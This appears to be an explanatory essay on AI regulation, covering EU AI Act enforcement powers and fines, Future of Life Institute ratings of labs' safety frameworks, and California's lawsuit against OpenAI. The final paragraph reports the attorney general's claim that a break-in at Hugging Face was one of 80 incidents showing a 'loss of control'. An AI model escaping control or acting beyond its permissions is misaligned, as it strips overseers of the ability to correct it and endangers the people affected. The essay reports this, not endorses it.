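The European Union has the strongest powers over the models themselves. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the AI Act to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is enough to affect a decision about whether to delay a release.

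The clearest early effect of the laws is on the documents companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions. One would expect both findings from laws that require a company to have a framework but let it decide most of the contents. More dangerous models might also explain why the frameworks became fuller, as with those of 2025.

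Comparing regions doesn't settle whether regulation improves companies' safety practices. Mistral, the best-known European developer, came last in the institute's ranking despite the AI Act. But the Act also covers American companies that sell models in Europe, so they can't serve as an unregulated comparison group. The institute attributes the ratings of two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Z.ai, largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. This suggests rules can improve a company's practices even when it has published no safety framework, although both companies still received low grades.

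In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI announced its agreements with evaluators shortly afterwards, but the lawsuit can't have started the negotiations, because the company had said in October that it was finalising the agreements. If the case proceeds, the state may be able to obtain internal messages and testimony about why OpenAI trained, paused and released its models when it did.
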